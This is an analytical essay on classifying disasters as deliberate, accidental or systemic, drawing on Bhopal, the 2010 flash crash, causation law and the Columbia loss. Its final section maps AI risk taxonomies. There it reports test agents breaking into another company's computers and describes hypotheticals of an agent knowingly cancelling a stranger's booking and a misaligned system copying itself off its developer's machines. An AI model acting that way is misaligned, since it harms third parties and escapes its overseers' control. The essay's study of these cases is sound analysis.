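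The Indian government was seeking compensation on behalf of the victims, so it had reason to blame Union Carbide, a rich foreign company. In December 1985 the authorities closed a judge's inquiry into the disaster. The Bulletin quotes a press report that government lawyers were worried about what the judge might find. If the judge had blamed the state and national governments as well as the Indian subsidiary, Union Carbide might have paid less. The government and the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

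### The condition of the plant

Both inquiries found that nobody had installed the slip blinds and that the tank's alarms were not working. The refrigeration system had no refrigerant. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, was idle, and the flare, which should have burned it, was out of order.

Macleod connects these failures to cost-cutting. The plant was losing money, and a 1983 programme made deep cuts in staffing, maintenance and training. The company planned to close the plant for good by the end of 1984. Public authorities did little to make up for the plant's failures. The plant had reported three serious accidents to the state's factory inspector in 1981 and 1982 and kept operating. Slums had grown up around it on land zoned for industry, and the city had no emergency plan for a leak.

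This is the main evidence that the disaster was systemic. But it is less clear how many lives the missing equipment would have saved. Macleod argued in 2014 that working safety systems could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. In a later article in the Bulletin, she wrote that the gas would probably have overwhelmed even a working scrubber, and that nobody will ever know whether the flare could have handled it. Her case is stronger for refrigeration, which might have given the operators time to react, and for storing less MIC.

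The one-agent test also gives a mixed result. With so many defences out of order, another mistake could have started a similar leak. In September 1984 Union Carbide received a safety survey of Bhopal's sister plant in West Virginia, which warned that leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the MIC tanks (Bhopal Medical Appeal, *Rethinking Bhopal*). However, the Bhopal plant had less than a month left to operate, and it might well have reached its closing date safely if one worker had put down a hose.

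It is also doubtful that financial pressure left the managers no choice. Macleod, who worked at an ICI fertiliser factory in Scotland that was also losing money, says that the company ran its plants properly until it closed them. The comparison is not quite fair, because ICI's management had just seen what happened at Bhopal. But it suggests that different managers could have responded to similar losses more safely.

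### Sorting the disagreements about Bhopal

Union Carbide and the Indian inquiry disagreed about the facts at a single causal level, that of workers and pipes. A camera filming the tank all night would have shown whether somebody connected a hose to it, and perhaps who it was. The disagreement over whether it was sabotage or an accident is therefore not evidence that the class depends on the level examined.

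The film would not show whether to call the disaster systemic. Someone who believes in the saboteur and someone who blames the filter washing can both think that cost-cutting and weak regulation turned a ruined tank of chemicals into thousands of deaths. Macleod takes this kind of view when she says that the company was responsible for containing the consequences within the site, whatever let the water in. Here people can accept the same facts and choose different causal levels, so this disagreement does support the claim.

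Some disagreements about the wider causes are still factual. Union Carbide says its safety systems would have kept water from accidentally entering the tank. This is hard to reconcile with the missing slip blinds, which the company's own investigation acknowledged.

The sabotage theory also includes both deliberate and accidental elements. According to CrimeTalk, the employee in Union Carbide's version wanted to spoil a batch of chemicals, not to cause a disaster. Like the woman who shoved the man in the shop, he would count as a deliberate cause because he wanted some harm, even though he would have killed thousands of people by accident.

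Other disagreements are about the meaning of words. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former executives of the subsidiary, one of whom had already died, of causing death by negligence. The book that NCJRS summarises calls the disaster "corporate murder". Both descriptions concern the company's managers, so the causal level is much the same. The disagreement is over how much the managers had to know or want before their conduct counts as deliberate, which was also the difficulty in the Tempe case.

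### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash did far less harm than Bhopal, but the evidence about it is much better because computers recorded every trade.

Staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was worth about $55,000 that day. Bad news about Greek debt had already made traders nervous, and by 2.30 p.m. the value of offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning.

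At 2.32 an investment company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its other holdings against a fall in prices. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The company used a program with a target of selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The times and figures in the table come from the joint report.

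| Eastern time | What happened | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32 | The program starts selling | Falling |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders, who buy and sell by computer at great speed, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated | Falls about 3 per cent |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but end up with only about 200 more than before | Falls another 1.7 per cent, to 1,056 |
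| 2.45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds | No trades |
| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes | Stabilises, then recovers |
| 2.51 | The program stops selling | Rising |

The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. When the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, the number of trades rose, so the program sold faster even though few investors wanted to keep what it was selling.

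The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their computers to pause if prices moved too sharply. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, some shares had hardly any buyers left. A few trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

### Was the big sale to blame?

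The investment company wanted to protect itself, not to crash the market, so if its sale caused the crash, the cause was accidental. Yet nothing malfunctioned, since the program sold as instructed. Someone could still call the choice of program careless.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the sale as legitimate. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. CME was an interested party, but its figures do not contradict the joint report. Both imply, for example, that more than half of the contracts were sold after the price had started to recover.

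However, the number of trades is a poor measure of selling pressure when computers are passing the same contracts around. The joint report also counts longer-term investors' net purchases and sales. Between 2.32 and 2.45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 from the program, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. Without the program, the sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, close to what the buyers bought. This calculation is too simple, because people would have traded differently if the price had not been falling, but it suggests that the program's sale mattered a great deal.

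The speed of the sale probably mattered more than its size. Within the previous year the same company had made a sale at least as large, but it had used several methods, some of which accounted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

The joint report did not blame a market manipulator. In 2015, however, the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), his program typically placed four to six very large offers to sell at prices slightly above the market. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the offers too, so that hardly anyone could accept them. Other traders saw the offers and expected the price to fall,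 so some of them sold. Sarao made money by trading on the resulting small price swings.

Sarao later admitted the allegations and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash. It changed its orders over 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. At times those orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell.

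This was certainly deliberate manipulation, but whether it caused the crash is much less certain. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2.40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. On other days, according to the CFTC's complaint, the price typically rebounded when he switched the program off. On 6 May it fell by more than 5 per cent in the next six minutes. His orders may still have scared off buyers earlier in the afternoon, leaving the market weaker when the big sale came.

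When it announced the charges, the CFTC (2015) said only that Sarao contributed to an imbalance that contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. A legal commentary, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, calls the claim that he caused the crash unsupported. But the economist Terence Hendershott told the court in a statement for the CFTC that the program had contributed to the crash (Lofchie, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*).

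Sarao also had no obvious reason to want a crash. He wanted small, temporary falls that he could profit from. If his orders helped cause the crash, he was much like the saboteur in Union Carbide's story, who wanted a small harm and helped cause a far larger one.

### The market as the cause

A day after the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that the links between markets had made things worse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) provides some of the best evidence for a systemic explanation, using records that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it.

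Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Their holdings had the same statistical relationship to price changes on all four days. The researchers also found that these traders and the slower middlemen together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the program was selling. Their unwillingness to hold more was normal in this market, so replacing one of them with another would have made little difference. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

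The joint report based part of its account on a first draft of this study, so the two are not fully independent. The study's findings concern only the E-mini, so they do not explain why some shares sold for a penny.

The five-second pause is further evidence for a systemic explanation. It applied to everyone, including the investment company and Sarao, yet prices stabilised as soon as it ended, while the big sale was still going on. The selling may have been about to die down anyway, but the timing suggests that the pace of trading was an important cause. In this respect the crash resembled Perrow's normal accidents.

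### Sorting the disagreements about the crash

Investigators of the flash crash had something like the imaginary camera, a record of every trade, yet people still disagreed about the cause. This is partly because the record shows what traders did but not what would have happened if one of them had not traded. Whether the crash would have happened without Sarao is a factual question about cause and effect, even though nobody can rerun the afternoon to answer it. The same is true of the dispute between CME Group and the regulators over how much the big sale mattered.

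New evidence also explains some of the change in labels. The deliberate explanation became prominent in 2015 because the CFTC had made public what Sarao did, and recognizing it did not require examining a different causal level.

The disagreement between those who blame a trader for the flash crash and those who blame the market is different, because both explanations can be true. Someone can accept the joint report's finding that the big sale set off the crash and still say that a market with so few willing buyers was likely to crash sooner or later, whoever sold. Chilton mentioned both the sale and the links between markets in one short statement. The compatibility of these explanations is the best support the flash crash gives to the claim that the class depends on the causal level examined.

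But the class can also change when the level stays the same. The investment company and Sarao were both single traders, acting in the same market on the same afternoon. If both contributed, the crash had an accidental cause and a deliberate one at the same level, and a person who names only one of them has picked between two causes without changing the level.

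## How far back should causes be traced?

The shop in the earlier example sold its televisions cheaply because it had too many. Perhaps its buyer ordered too many because he was tired, and he was tired because his baby had cried all night. Every cause has earlier causes, so anyone who classifies a disaster by its cause needs a rule for where to stop.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that a chain of events has no well-defined start. Investigators can always add an earlier event, so the root cause they name depends on where they stop. But some stopping points are better than others for a given purpose, such as helping a judge decide who should be held responsible for a harm or helping an engineer decide what to change.

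### Deliberate acts in law

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described how judges pick causes from the many conditions behind an event. They relied mainly on two principles, which Summers calls abnormality and choice in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but we call only the match the cause because oxygen is normally there.

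When we trace the causes of a harm, we usually continue back through natural events but stop at a person's free, deliberate and informed act. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and just as the flames are dying a second man pours petrol on them. The forest burns down. On their view the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, although there would have been no fire without the cigarette. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the first man would have caused the forest fire.

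The House of Lords followed this principle in *Kennedy* (2007). A man had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died, and the court held that the victim's own free choice broke the chain. There are several important exceptions:

- **The act was not free.** In *Pagett* (1983), a man fired at police while using a girl as a shield, and she died when they fired back. He was still a cause of her death, because the officers were defending themselves.
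- **The act was not informed.** Soviet leaders who fired missiles because of a false alarm would have acted on a mistake, so the search would continue to the warning system.
- **Someone had a duty to prevent the act.** In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for the stolen goods, even though the thief had acted quite deliberately.

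It can be hard to tell whether a choice was free. In *Wallace* (2018), a woman threw acid over her former partner, leaving him paralysed and in severe pain, and doctors in Belgium later ended his life at his request. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that she had caused his death, though the jury later acquitted her of murder. The civil law of negligence makes it even easier to trace harm back past a later act. According to *Novus actus* (2023), a guide by the law firm Mills & Reeve, a later act breaks the chain of causation only if it was not reasonably foreseeable.

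Under the legal rule, many catastrophes would count as deliberate, because the search for causes would stop at the first person who freely chose to do harm. It would rarely reach the incentives behind that choice.

### Experiments on causal chains

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason this way. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of events that ended badly, for example in a forest fire. Some causes were voluntary human acts and others physical events, and people tended to prefer the voluntary acts as explanations.

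The same researchers looked more closely at distance in a later paper, *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010). People generally favoured the most recent cause, but they traced the outcome through it to an earlier cause if that was a human action. This is close to what Hart and Honoré described. The preference for human actions seemed to depend partly on whether people thought the earlier cause was enough to bring about the outcome.

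Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate how far each event in a sequence had caused a bad outcome, and how much it was to blame. Their first experiment varied whether a candidate cause was an intentional act, an unintentional act or a physical event, and whether it came early or late in the chain. People rated intentional acts higher than the other two for both cause and blame, and later events higher than earlier ones. In a second experiment, people rated an act higher if its outcome was easier to foresee.

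People tracing causes seem to be drawn to voluntary acts and, separately, to recent events. One possible reason for the first is that a human choice looks like a natural place to stop. *The texture of causal construals* (Strickland, Silver and Keil, 2016) found in five sets of experiments, among other things, that people estimate fewer causes for psychological events than for physical ones.

These findings are less informative about systemic causes, because the researchers compared people's acts mainly with physical events such as the weather, not with budgets or rules. In many of the stories the people also acted independently, whereas in a company or an army one person's decision often shapes the next person's. Summers takes the experiments as support for Hart and Honoré's two principles, but evidence that people reason this way doesn't show that investigators should.

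### Familiar causes and known remedies

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described, without recommending, the pragmatic "stop-rule" that accident investigators use to end their search for causes. They work backwards until they reach something familiar enough to count as an explanation, or something they know how to fix.

According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, the search for causes tends to stop at the person or group nearest the accident who could have acted differently, and everyone else concludes that the system was sound until they undermined it.

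A plane crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much choice there is in where to stop tracing causes. An American Airlines pilot had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so he typed R into the navigation computer. The computer used R for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations of the wrong entry, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, poor training by the airline, the design of the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each would fully explain the error. An airline's head of training and a software designer could agree on what happened in the cockpit and still stop at different causes.

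If investigators stop at a cause they know how to fix, their skills determine which cause they find. An airline whose only remedy is retraining pilots will keep attributing accidents to pilot error.

### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be "proportional" to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. *Proportionality* (2021) explains this with his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Scarlet" is too specific an explanation because she would also have pecked at crimson, while "coloured" is too general because she would have ignored blue. "Red" is proportional because it includes everything about the colour that made a difference and nothing else. Yablo thought it was false that the scarlet caused her to peck, though one can accept the milder claim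 that "red" is the better explanation.

Proportionality is mostly about how specific a cause should be, not how far back to trace it. Comparing scarlet with red does not tell us whether to trace the peck back to Sophie's training, which is also a cause. But the condition helps explain why the class of a disaster can change with the question. In the example of the fifty skiers on the slope above the village, one skier's crossing is too specific to explain why the village was buried at some point that season, since the other forty-nine would probably have set off the avalanche without her. Her crossing is at about the right level of detail to explain why the village was buried at ten past three on a Tuesday.

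The condition can also favour strange causes. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever somebody tickles her. Then "a red target or a tickle" matches her pecking better than "a red target" does, but nobody would give that as the reason she pecked this time.

### Changes that lower the risk

A practical investigator can ignore these puzzles and stop tracing causes wherever someone could make a change that lowers the risk. This is more demanding than stopping at a known remedy, because the investigator needs evidence that the change would work and has to keep looking after finding one, in case there is a better one further back.

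The psychologist Mark Alicke describes three criteria for choosing a cause, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg named in 1970: what was abnormal (the "lantern"), what we can control (the "handle"), and who was at fault (the "stain"). The practical rule uses the handle criterion, and Hart and Honoré's principle of abnormality uses the lantern criterion.

Different people can change different causes of the same event. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), R. G. Collingwood imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver the cause was cornering too fast, for the county surveyor it was the surface of the road, and for the manufacturer it was the design of the car. Each names a cause he could do something about. Looking for a cause that someone can change therefore gives several answers, and choosing between them means comparing how much each change would help and what it would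 cost.

### The loss of Columbia

The investigation into the space shuttle Columbia is a good test of these rules because the investigators explained how far back they went and why. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed film of the launch the next day. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, extremely hot air got in through the damaged edge and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

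The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives strong evidence for this physical cause. Five separate lines of analysis, including the sensor readings and the recovered debris, led to the same conclusion. The board also considered wilful damage and found that it played no part.

The managers' decisions came next. Engineers asked three times during the flight for pictures of the wing, but the managers did not obtain them. Before any analysis had begun, they had decided that the foam was a maintenance problem to deal with after landing. Managers later told the board that "we couldn't have done anything about it anyway", but they had never studied the question. The board concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

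The board then asked why experienced managers had been so unconcerned. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which there were usable photographs, and over 22 years people at NASA had come to treat it as routine. The safety offices depended on money from the programmes they were supposed to check. One official was expected to assess his own activities independently. Budgets were tight, and the agency was under pressure to keep to the schedule for building the International Space Station.

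The board gave these organisational causes as much weight as the foam, mainly to prevent future accidents. It thought that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process, and that if NASA fixed the foam but not the organisation, something else would probably cause another accident. It did not mean that each was responsible for half of the loss, which would make little sense, since the crew would have come home without the foam strike.

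The loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 supported this view. A different component had failed, a seal in a booster rocket, but the board found that the institutional causes were much the same and that NASA had not fixed them. Outside reviewers had also criticised NASA's safety organisation in 1990 and 1999, so the board's criticism was not just hindsight. However, NASA flew 87 missions safely between the two disasters. An organisation can be dangerous and still succeed most of the time, but two losses are too few to estimate precisely how dangerous NASA was.

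### Where each rule would stop

Under the legal rule, the search does not end with the managers. They freely decided to do without pictures, but the decision was not informed, because they did not know the wing had a hole in it. Arguably they were ignorant because they had turned down the pictures, and a court might well call that negligent. But nobody made an informed choice to harm the crew, so we have to look for whatever was abnormal instead. It is unclear what that was, because foam strikes were abnormal under the Shuttle's design standards but had happened routinely during its history. If we go by the history, the abnormal thing was the size of the damage.

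Rasmussen's observation applies to events before the accident as well as to the investigation. After earlier flights, people at NASA found damage with a familiar cause, foam, and a known remedy, repair on the ground, so they had little reason to look further. After the accident, a tank engineer could have stopped at the foam, and an official in charge of staffing at the managers, but the board looked beyond both.

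By Yablo's condition, how far back to trace causes depends on the effect being explained. To explain why hot air entered Columbia's wing, the exact shape of the foam is too specific, and "debris hit the wing" is too general because most debris strikes had not made a hole. A blow hard enough to break that part of the wing is about right. To explain why NASA lost two shuttles after ignoring warnings, the foam is too specific, and so are the individual managers if others in their place would have decided much the same. NASA's way of handling risk is a better answer. This stretches Yablo's idea a little, since a foam strike is not a kind of management in the way that scarlet is a kind of red.

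The practical rule can point to causes at several levels. Warwick, writing for Flight International, counted 29 recommendations, of which NASA had to carry out 15 before the Shuttle could fly again. Those 15 mostly addressed the physical cause, for example by preventing foam loss and inspecting the craft in orbit. Most of the others concerned the organisation. The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* went further back, reporting that analysts also blamed Congress and the White House for underfunding the programme. Congress could correct that, though a NASA engineer could do little about it.

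| Rule | Where the search stops for Columbia | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Free, deliberate and informed act | No such act, so the abnormal event: an unusually damaging foam strike | Accidental |
| Familiar cause or known remedy | The foam or the managers, depending on who investigates | Accidental |
| Proportionality | The broken wing edge for this loss, NASA's handling of risk for the pattern of losses | Accidental or systemic |
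| Change that lowers the risk | The tank, inspection in orbit, independent safety staff, the budget | Both |

Under all of these rules, the loss was not deliberate. Whether it counts as systemic varies from rule to rule, depending mostly on whether we are trying to explain the loss of one shuttle or prevent the loss of another.

The shuttle's return to flight shows why one stopping point might not be enough. NASA redesigned the tank, but another large piece of foam came off on the next flight, in July 2005. It missed the shuttle. This time the crew inspected their craft in orbit, and NASA stopped further flights for about a year. The technical fix had been incomplete, but people now treated the foam as a danger. It is hard to say how much of that change came from the board's organisational recommendations and how much from memory of the seven deaths.

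### Replacing the chain

Leveson thinks the search for the right link in a chain of events is part of the problem. She accepts that event chains work well for simple systems and for accidents in which a component breaks, but they work badly when every component does what its designers intended.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its computer controlled both the supply of catalyst, which started the reaction, and the flow of cooling water. As instructed, the programmers had set the computer to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, when it had just added the catalyst and only begun to increase the water flow. It therefore kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. The low oil was a trivial fault and the computer had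 followed its instructions exactly, but nothing ensured that the reactor never ran without enough cooling.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) explains that she attributes accidents to inadequate control, or inadequate enforcement of safety constraints, at each level of a system's development and operation. A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe, such as "the reactor must have enough cooling water while it contains catalyst".

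Each constraint needs a controller, which can be a machine, a person or an organisation. The controller acts on the level below and receives information back from it. It also needs a model of what is happening there, whether that is a line of software or a manager's belief. Control can fail because the controller does nothing, does the wrong thing, or acts at the wrong time, and often the reason is that its model is wrong. An investigator using STAMP therefore works through roughly these steps:

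1. Identify the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the levels of control, from the machinery up to managers and regulators.
3. At each level, find out what control was missing or inadequate.
4. Find out why the people involved thought they were acting sensibly, given what they knew and the pressures on them.

The table applies this approach to the board's findings about Columbia.

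| Level | What had to be true | How control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tank engineers | No foam may hit the Shuttle hard enough to damage it | They had not stopped foam from coming off |
| Mission managers | Someone must find serious damage before re-entry | They believed foam was harmless and did without the pictures that could have corrected them |
| Safety staff | Someone independent must be able to challenge the managers | They depended on the Shuttle programme for money and information |
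| NASA's leaders and Congress | The programme must have enough money and time to fly safely | They allowed budgets and schedules to squeeze it |

No row is the root cause. The failures also affected each other, and *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) includes causal loops among the things an analyst should look for. Columbia may have involved one such loop. Every safe landing after a foam strike made foam look less dangerous, so managers had less reason to investigate the next strike, and without investigating, they never learned how much the safe landings had depended on luck.

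STAMP makes systemic causes harder to overlook because the analyst has to fill in every level. It also makes the distinction between accident and sabotage less important, since either way an investigator would ask why the defences failed, as Macleod does about Bhopal.

But the method does not settle where to stop, so somebody still has to decide whether the top level is NASA, Congress or the voters. It also takes a lot of work, and a simpler tool may be enough for a broken component. The Columbia board used a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to everything that might have caused it, to check more than 3,000 elements. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. That is a good reason not to rely on these tools alone, but the fault tree served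 the board well for the physical cause.

### Blame and prevention

Some people worry, with some reason, that tracing causes further back dilutes responsibility. If NASA's culture caused the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, perhaps no individual was responsible. Trachtenberg made a similar complaint about historians who blame railway timetables for the First World War.

However, holding one person responsible does not make another less responsible. Pagett was no less guilty because a police officer fired the fatal shot. Looking further back can also reveal more people who are responsible, such as an executive who cut the maintenance budget after engineers had warned him. Investigators lose track of responsibility when they blame "the culture" instead of the people who made the decisions, without asking who shaped that culture and what they knew.

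The lack of direct evidence is a bigger problem. The Columbia board had sensor readings and wreckage to show what the foam did, but nothing so direct could show what different managers, or a better-funded NASA, would have done. Uncertainty also grows with each step in an explanation. If five steps are each 80 per cent likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent. An explanation that begins with a budget decision in the 1970s may have many more than five steps.

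Investigators should sometimes trace causes further back, because a distant cause can have evidence of its own. The 1990 and 1999 reviews of NASA's safety organisation, for example, did not depend on any theory about foam. How much evidence we need also depends on how we will use it. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt before it sends a manager to prison, but NASA can sensibly pay for independent safety staff if there is a fair chance that they will prevent another disaster. Weak evidence can still lead to bad policy, since unnecessary procedures cost money and can complicate a system, but such a mistake is usually easier to correct than a wrongful conviction.

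Leveson distinguishes between investigating an accident to assign blame and investigating it to prevent the next one. Someone who wants to assign blame often stops after finding a suitable person, which may be too early to learn why that person's mistake was possible. The two aims can also interfere with each other. Dekker argues that threatening operators with punishment teaches them not to get caught, so they stop reporting problems, including real dangers. The Columbia board seems to have had this in mind when it took some evidence from NASA staff off the record so that they would speak frankly.

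Blame and prevention therefore often need different stopping points, and sometimes separate inquiries. American law partly separates them for transport accidents by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The separation can't be complete, because punishment is partly meant to prevent harm, and a manager who never expects to be held accountable for ignoring a warning has one less reason to act on it.

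## How does the classification apply to harm caused by AI systems?

In the disasters described so far, only people could have intended the harm. The trading program in the flash crash sold too fast, but nobody asked what it intended because it could not intend anything. That question is harder to avoid with newer AI systems. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. It can take a harmful step that nobody asked for, and write down its reasons first. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

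### Ways of dividing the causes

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by whether the danger arises before or after deployment, and by whether it comes from someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings or the system itself. Critch and Russell (2023) classified harm by who is responsible, with separate classes for harm that no single developer is responsible for and harm that a company knowingly allows. Hendrycks and his co-authors (2023) listed malicious use, an AI race, careless organisations and "rogue" AIs. The first three are close to deliberate, systemic and accidental causes, but the fourth does not clearly fit any of them.

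The table shows roughly how the classes in four more recent schemes correspond. The schemes come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by Google DeepMind; *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas textbook; and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which describes an MIT database.

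| Scheme | A person wants the harm | The system pursues a harmful course | An error that no person or system wanted | Many actors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | malicious use | malfunctions (loss of control) | malfunctions (poor reliability) | systemic risks |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse | misalignment | mistakes | structural risks |
| Grey and Segerie | misuse | misalignment | no class, but accidents "amplify" other risks | systemic risks |
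| Slattery and colleagues | human, intentional | AI, intentional | human or AI, unintentional | no code |

The international report's "malfunctions" class is the broadest of these. According to IISD, a policy institute that summarised the report, it includes both unreliable systems and a possible loss of control. It therefore groups a system that gives a wrong answer with one that resists its operators, which makes sense if harms are classified only by whether a person wanted the result.

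Shah, who defended the word "accident" in the argument over Krueger's post, now groups risks with his colleagues by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because this affects the remedy. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm that the developer does not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

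Under the plan's classification, structural risks come from several people, organisations or systems acting together. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This is the one-agent test with AI systems added to the list of agents. Allan Dafoe, one of the plan's authors, proposed the structural perspective with Zwetsloot in 2019.

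Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave some harms out. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Their plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. They think testing and other ordinary safety practices make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply.

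Grey and Segerie treat accidents as one of several "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. This is reasonable when an accident leads to some other harm, such as when a leak puts a dangerous model into a criminal's hands. But it leaves the burnt-out power line without a class. They also count competition between developers as an amplifier, although it is a standard example of a systemic cause. Their systemic risks are mostly effects that AI might have on society as it spreads, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. The international report uses "systemic" similarly, for effects on jobs and human autonomy. Both schemes use the word to describe the form of the harm at least as much as its cause.

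### Counting intentions

Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and gave each of the 1,480 with enough detail three separate codes instead of a single label.

| Code | Most common | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (who or what causes it) | AI system, 42% | human, 38%; both together or unclear, 21% |
| Intent | intentional, 35%; unintentional, 35% | unclear, about 30% |
| Timing | after deployment, 62% | before deployment, 13%; both or unclear, 25% |

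With separate codes for entity and intent, "AI, intentional" and "human, intentional" no longer have to share a class or be obscured by different terms. The database can also record that a harm was unintentional without suggesting that nobody was at fault.

However, the counts measure how often authors list a risk, not how likely the risk is. The intent code is also broader than the deliberate class because it includes any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By this standard, the factory owner who polluted a river to save money caused an intentional harm. The 35 per cent therefore includes foreseen side effects, but the published figures don't show how many.

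The scheme has no code for a systemic cause. "Competitive dynamics" appears in the project's other taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of harm or hazard. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either a human or an AI is a simplification when the risk results from the two interacting. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

### Whose intention counts?

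Suppose Alice asks an agent to book her a table on Saturday at a restaurant that is already full. She gets a table, and a stranger called Carlos loses his. This could happen in several ways:

- Alice tells the agent to cancel somebody else's booking. This is misuse.
- Alice asks only for a table. The agent works out that cancelling Carlos's booking would free one, notes that the restaurant would object, and does it anyway. This is misalignment.
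- The agent tries to cancel an old booking of Alice's, but the restaurant has mixed up its records and Carlos's booking disappears. This is a mistake.
- Everybody in town has an agent, and the agents book tables everywhere and cancel late. The restaurant starts to overbook, and on Saturday Carlos is the one without a chair. This is a structural risk.

The harm to Carlos is the same in each case, but the second case is the difficult one to classify. Neither Alice nor the agent's developer wanted anyone to lose a table, so the cause is accidental if only people's intentions count. If the agent's aims also count, the cause is deliberate, because the agent used the cancellation to get the table. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues took the first view in their 2020 grid, where only human knowledge and intentions count.

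One objection to the second view is that a computer program cannot want anything. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by using what they call a very expansive notion of knowing. It includes biases that training has built into a system, and even cases in which training has taught the system to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. This makes the definition usable without a theory of machine minds. However, some misaligned systems would not count as acting deliberately even if we treated them as people, because a person who honestly believes he is helping does not want to do harm.

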